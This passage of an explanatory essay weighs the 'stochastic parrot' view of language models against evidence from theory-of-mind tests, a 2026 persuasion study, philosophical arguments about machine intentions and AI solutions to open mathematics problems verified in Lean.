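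Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than the average score. A machine that gets a hundred products like 3 × 7 right but fails on 213 × 261 hasn't learned to multiply, although it scored 99%. The argument is sound if the altered stories are as easy as they look, which is doubtful for some of them. The cat stories still say that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which suggests the old answer. When Strachan, Albergo and colleagues gave 757 people alterations of this kind (*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, 2024), the people failed half of them, and the GPT models also did badly.

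Kosinski's final version, published in 2024, met part of the criticism. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that models could not have memorised them. Each task had eight stories, a mix of false-belief stories and matched controls in which the character knew the truth, and a model had to get all eight right. A model guessing between two answers for each story would solve one task in 256 on average. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, which *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes as comparable to six-year-old children. The results with controls therefore confirmed Ullman's doubts about GPT-3.5, but not to the same extent about GPT-4.

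Strachan and colleagues also tested whether models understand hints, the task closest to the guest's remark about the cold. GPT-4 did better than people on hints, irony and stories involving lies and misdirection, and its results held up on newly written items. It did worse on faux pas. In one story, Lisa tells Jill that her curtains are horrible, not realising that Jill has just bought them. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that it couldn't tell from the story. But when the researchers asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time. It had apparently been reluctant to commit to an inference it could make. Llama 2 did better than people on the original question, but follow-up tests suggested that it was biased towards answering that characters don't know things.

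None of this shows how a model gets its answers. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) ask for tests like those researchers have developed for animals, which could rule out simpler explanations such as learned associations. A model may also identify a belief and fail to use it. In one story that Yuling Gu and colleagues wrote in 2024, a shopper picks up a sealed tin of mouldy crisps. Most models correctly answered that she didn't know about the mould, but they often failed to predict that she would pay for the tin.

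### A model's picture of its user

In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and social class from the activations of a Llama 2 chat model during a conversation. The probes did far better than chance. When the researchers edited the activations to indicate a different kind of user, the model's replies changed to suit that user. The chatbot therefore represented its user in a way that affected what it wrote. This representation might have been crude, since other language models had generated the conversations used to train the probes and probably relied on stereotypes.

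The 2021 definition, however, rules out any model of the reader's state of mind, which does not include social class. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues came closer to testing this in 2025, when they studied how Llama 3 70B handles stories in which two characters each fill a container, sometimes without seeing what the other does. They found activations that link each character with the contents that character knows about, and others that record whether one character can see the other. Replacing these activations changed the model's answers about who believed what, as the researchers had predicted.

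One of these experiments found a representation of the user that doesn't include the user's beliefs, and the other found representations of what characters in a story believe. Together they make it more likely that a chatbot estimates what its user believes, but they don't establish it.

### Persuasion without much of a picture

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) first reported in June 2026 that AI systems are better than experts at changing people's minds. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated the policy again. The experts were elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the policies and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic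 did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The result bears on communicative intent because one might expect chatbots to be poor at persuasion if they lacked any picture of their readers.

In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, they found that the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations.

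The AI systems' persuasive advantage probably came from the length and speed of their messages, and had little to do with reading minds. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to a human length and speed, their lead over debaters who had practised against an AI disappeared. Across the 13 conditions, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the slowed-down AI systems made about 12 per conversation and were no more persuasive than the coached debaters, who made between four and five.

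The participants' ratings fit the reader-illusion claim well. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate, as a share of the total (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt 6.8 points out of 100 less understood by the AI systems with the limits on length and speed, although they rated those systems as more human. Shorter messages leave less room to respond to what someone has said, so feeling less understood wasn't necessarily an illusion. But a large supply of relevant claims could persuade people whether or not a model had any idea what they were thinking, so persuading them is weak evidence of communicative intent.

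### Whether such states add up to intentions

Jacob Andreas defended a middle position in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). A model continuing a letter from an angry landlord will make better predictions if it infers from the opening lines what the writer believes and wants. The inferred aim shapes the continuation, much as a real landlord's aim would shape his letter. On Andreas's view, a pretrained model represents the intentions of possible authors. He didn't conclude that the model has beliefs and aims of its own, since its training text comes from many writers who disagree. Post-training makes one such author, a helpful assistant, appear in nearly every conversation. Critics of the parrot account can say that this author's aims are now the system's own, and defenders can compare them to the aims of a character in a play.

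Reto Gubelmann (2024) denies that language models can perform speech acts such as asserting or promising. He argues that using language is normally a way of acting, and that acting requires intentions, which only autonomous organisms can have. A language model is a mechanism whose purposes come from outside it. He thinks future systems might become autonomous, because transformers have already taken a first step towards organising themselves. His argument depends on the premise about organisms, which many philosophers reject. Neither the rhymes nor the theory-of-mind tests affect it, because it doesn't depend on what the models write.

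Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein (2024) hold that having beliefs and desires requires internal representations and a stable disposition to act on them. They argue that language models meet the conditions set by each of the main philosophical theories of representation, but they find the evidence for a stable disposition to act inconclusive. Rhyme planning is better evidence of representation than of a stable disposition, because the model keeps the target word only until the end of the line.

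Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) go much further in *Going Whole Hog*. They start from everyday observations, for example that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. Answering a question implies knowing something, knowledge implies belief, and acting implies intending, so they conclude that ChatGPT has the full set of mental states. Bender and Inie would dispute the initial observations and describe the same event as a system producing output. These observations need support, because ELIZA also seemed to ask its users questions. Cappelen and Dever could reply that ELIZA stops seeming to do so after a few unusual inputs, while ChatGPT's answers keep making sense over long conversations on almost any subject. That is a real difference, but it makes their argument depend on how robust the behaviour is, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider that robustness unsettled.

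Agents are harder to reconcile with the no-intent claim than chatbots are, because in several incidents in 2026 they wrote messages to other agents and to people in pursuit of a task. A critic of the parrot account will say that when an agent writes a message to get its recipient to do something, and rewords it when it fails, the agent has something that functions as a communicative intention. A defender will answer that people set the task and built the system, and that requests and reminders of this kind are common in the training text. The critic's case would be stronger if researchers edited an agent's internal estimate of what the recipient knows and the message changed to match. That result still wouldn't show that the agent meets Grice's other conditions, which no experiment described so far has tested.

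## Solutions to problems whose answers were not in the training data

If a model only reuses sequences from its training text, it should do badly on problems with no published solution. GPT-4's texts combining five named skills were probably new, but their quality was partly a matter of judgement. In mathematics, a program can often check the answer, and a long proof is very unlikely to be correct by accident.

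An early example was FunSearch, which Google DeepMind described in December 2023. It worked on a generalized version of a problem from the card game Set, in which each of 81 cards has four features with three possible values each. Players look for three cards that are all alike or all different on every feature. The largest collection without such a trio has 20 cards. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and the largest such collection mathematicians had found contained 496. FunSearch found one with 512. A language model wrote short programs for building collections, another program ran them and scored the results, and the best programs went back into the prompt as examples. The new collection can't have come from the training text, but the language model depended heavily on the scoring program.

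### Tests with unpublished answers

In February 2026, a group of mathematicians gave AI developers a week to solve ten research-level questions in a challenge called First Proof (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). The questions came from the mathematicians' own unpublished work, so the answers existed but weren't online. Harvey's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* (2026) credits OpenAI with solving five. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

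FrontierMath, a test run by the research institute Epoch AI, avoids that difficulty by asking for answers that a program can check. When its hardest level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and it later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

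These scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the new Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public. The main scores use only the 41 private ones, so 97.6% means 40 correct answers. The errors can't account for most of the rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored 58%.

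Leaked answers are a more serious worry. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch withheld the other 20. If the corrected set contains only problems from the original one, at least 13 of its 41 private problems were withheld, and Astra solved at least 12 of those withheld problems. So unless OpenAI has gained access to more problems since, leaks can't explain the result.

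The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games that require little specialist knowledge and come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve all of them, while the best model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. In September the foundation tested Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The lower score is the one to compare with other models' scores, because the higher one also depends on OpenAI's software. Managing the context doesn't give a model the rules of an unfamiliar game, so both results count against the recombination claim, though neither shows how much Astra had practised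 on similar games.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Unlike the First Proof and FrontierMath questions, whose answers somebody already knew, the problems in the test described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) were unsolved. The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues online. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Bloom chose 68 of the 652 that remained open in August 2026, based on their interest and difficulty. A solution to any of the 68 would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

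Models must answer in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A proof-checking program then checks that every step follows from the ones before. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model works without human help for up to 72 hours and $300 per problem. It has no internet connection but can consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, run calculations and test draft proofs in Lean.

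Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 |

Epoch reports that all 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed. In total, 14 of 192 attempts succeeded, or about 7%. If every attempt at every problem had the same 7% chance, the probability of solving a given problem six times out of six would be about 1 in 7 million. Astra could therefore solve problem 74 reliably, not just by luck, but couldn't solve most of the others. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, and Epoch concluded that such breakthroughs were real but still fairly uncommon.

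By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release by OpenAI. The models Epoch had tested by then had no training data from after June, so they can't have memorised the solutions.

### Which results outsiders have checked

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that a panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but did not endorse the findings.

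OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The cause was a wrong sign in a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), and OpenAI also revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, worried mainly about the rest, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

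Later in October OpenAI claimed three more major results. It published its model's work on two of them: a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about turning a needle in a small space, and a disproof of a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. The third is a 1,147-page proof concerning the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. OpenAI is letting only a committee of five physicists examine it, so outsiders cannot yet check the claim. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes mathematicians' frustration with this secrecy.

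The best-checked and most famous result is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed with Claude and released on 20 November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement, and several checkers by different programmers had accepted the proof.

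### What a proof checker doesn't settle

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file. A mathematician still has to confirm that this statement matches the problem people care about, and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

A readable paper and the Lean proof released with it can also contain different arguments. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and released both a paper and Lean code. A month later a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the code doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, only the proof in the code has been checked by Lean.

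The checker itself can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made Lean accept a bogus proof a few lines long. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland (2026) used to compile Alpöge's code in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Acceptance by Lean alone would therefore have left some doubt. The other checkers largely remove that doubt, especially two that have been mathematically proven never to accept a false proof.

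### Where the answers came from

When a model correctly answers a problem that is thought to be unsolved, the answer may still come from a published solution that few people know about. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, didn't know about. This was useful retrieval, but GPT-5 had not solved the problems itself. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and the executive deleted it.

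A person can also supply the idea in the prompt. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. Researchers in Copenhagen told the *New York Times* that they had studied the system for four years and shared their findings with Claude. If so, Claude was given part of the discovery, and the result is poor evidence of what it can find by itself, even though the discovery was new to the scientific literature. The origin of the Navier–Stokes result is also disputed. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the problem, using an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. They allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

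Alpöge says he started the Riemann proof from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in a simpler field. Stepanov's method relies on calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge substituted a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and wrote that near the end it "far outpaced me", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together, but weaker evidence of what the model can do alone. The Erdős test is better evidence of what models can do alone, because they had no help.

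Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it builds on structures that people created, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* report. The proof does build on those structures, but Stepanov also built on earlier work. If using known methods in a new argument counts as recombination, then nearly all mathematics is recombination.

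Reporting only successes makes a model look more reliable than it is. When OpenAI announced ten solutions by an early version of Astra in August, Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success. In October, OpenAI gave the total as 4,000. If each of the 372 families answers a different problem, the model produced a publishable result on about 9% of them, and some of those results were wrong. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too. Selective reporting doesn't affect whether a proof is correct, so each verified solution still needs an explanation.

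### Whether search and a checker do the work

Defenders of the parrot account credit these solutions to the checker that picks them out, since a system that generates enough text will sometimes produce something correct.

How far this can go depends on when the checking happens. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and a model guesses each one correctly half the time. The chance of getting every step right in one blind attempt is

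0.5¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻³¹

If a checker examines every step and the model guesses again until it passes, each step takes two guesses on average, so the whole proof takes about 200. The results for other levels of skill are:

| Chance of guessing a step correctly | Chance of 100 correct steps in one attempt | Average guesses with a check after every step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 200 |
| 90% | 0.003% | 111 |
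| 99% | 37% | 101 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 100 |

When attempts are checked only at the end, making more of them hardly improves a poor guesser's chance of success. OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes for just under four days, according to *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, an article on the Czech news site e15. If each agent had made a million blind attempts at a 100-step proof, guessing each step correctly half the time, the chance of even one success would still have been less than 1 in 10²⁰. To succeed with only a final check, a system must get nearly every step right or notice its own mistakes.

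Some of the results were reached without an external checker guiding the search. According to OpenAI's statement about the ten solutions of August, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a model found the solutions, people and the same model wrote them up, and the model then translated them into Lean. On that account, Lean confirmed the solutions but did not help find them. FrontierMath's Tier 4 checks only the final answer. If its problems took 100 steps each, a score of 97.6% would mean about one uncorrected mistake in every 4,000 steps. Models can test parts of their reasoning by running code, so the network may not account for all of that reliability, but they got no feedback on whether they were on the right track.

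Checks along the way make the search explanation more plausible. FunSearch scored every program, which let it build on partial success. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents working largely autonomously translated the proof of the theorem into Lean in 11 days in August 2026. Their unit of work was a single theorem, which they posted with its proof once the proof had been accepted (Anthropic, 2026). An agent could therefore fail at one theorem many times without damaging the rest of the work.

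The figure of 200 guesses assumes that the checker identifies the right step, but Lean checks only whether a step is valid. "2 + 2 = 4" is a valid line in a proof about prime numbers, but it doesn't advance the proof. Suppose there are ten valid moves at each of 100 steps and only one of the ten leads to the proof. Lean will accept all ten, so a system that picks among them at random will find the proof once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. The system needs something other than Lean to guide its choice among valid moves.

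For Fermat's Last Theorem, Andrew Wiles and later mathematicians had already supplied the route. The agents proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 97% of them, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. One would expect few dead ends when the route is known. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a project to do the same translation by hand, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The open Erdős problems had no known route, so Astra had to choose what to try, though Lean could detect wrong steps.

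Search with a checker explains well how a system can avoid made-up answers even though its model produces them, but not why the model's proposals are good enough for the search to finish. Post-training on checked answers partly explains this, because the model has, in a sense, already done some of the searching during training. However, such a model no longer fits the 2021 definition well, because its probabilities reflect more than how often sequences occur together.

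### Flocks of parrots

*Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) extends the metaphor to agent systems, describing them as parrots stacked together so that the output of one becomes the input of another. Salvaggio compares these systems to high-frequency trading algorithms. He accepts that they have become more reliable by producing many outputs and having other agents verify them, and that they can rewrite code until it works. He denies that these improvements change what the models are or make anyone accountable for the result.

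The arithmetic of checking is a difficulty for the metaphor. Replace Lean with a second model that approves every correct step but also misses 20% of the wrong ones. If the first model is right half the time, 50 of every 100 steps it proposes are correct and get through, along with 10 of the 50 wrong ones. Five-sixths of the approved steps are then correct, and the chance that 100 approved steps are all correct is

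(5/6)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 80 million

If the second model misses only 1% of the wrong steps, the chance is 37%. Models that can't tell good steps from bad ones gain very little by checking one another. So when a group of models succeeds at a long task, either some of them can judge steps well or there is a reliable check from outside the group.

Salvaggio's argument is stronger for ordinary software, where such checks are incomplete. He imagines a household finance calculator with a fixed value buried in its code. It works for the single man who had it made, but leads to overdraft fees for a single mother who uses it later. The calculator would have passed every test the man ran. The statement at the top of the Lean file raises the same problem, but most software has no expert-vetted statement of what it should do. Salvaggio concludes that people should treat model-written code as untrustworthy until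 someone has verified it, which is sensible whether or not the models are stochastic parrots.

### From performance to understanding

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that people should judge machines as they judge one another. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil understands algebra gives her a variety of problems, including unfamiliar ones, without looking inside her head. If she keeps solving them, he concludes that she understands. No single answer proves it, but other explanations become less likely as she solves more problems. Chen and colleagues hold that, by this standard, language models already have human-level general intelligence.

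The usual objection is that correct output doesn't show how a system produced it. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation and looks up the next one. It would talk like a person but understand nothing, so good performance doesn't logically guarantee understanding. The machine is a poor model of the results on open problems, though, because someone has to write its replies in advance, and nobody had written the proofs.

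A better form of the objection is that models and pupils have different patterns of strengths and weaknesses. Teachers know that a pupil who has only memorised the examples will fail on new problems, so success on new problems is good evidence that she has done more than memorise. Some models have solved hard problems but failed on easy ones with an altered rule, so the same success is weaker evidence about a model. To find out how a model reached its answer, researchers have to examine its internal procedures, and nobody outside OpenAI can do that with its unreleased model. OpenAI published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families.

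These results don't show whether a system understands language in Bender and Koller's sense, which requires working out what a person is trying to communicate. A Lean proof is a string of symbols that has to obey explicit rules, so a system can produce one without doing that. But the proofs do refute the idea that a system trained mainly on text can handle only problems like those it has seen.

To mathematicians, understanding a proof usually means knowing why it works well enough to explain it and use its ideas elsewhere. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his own work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood it. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, made the same point about the Riemann proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge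 based his account of Claude's part on a machine-written summary, and warned that it "might make zero sense". If a model could explain such a proof clearly, answer mathematicians' questions about it and apply its central idea to a different problem, Chen and colleagues would have much better evidence than the proof alone.
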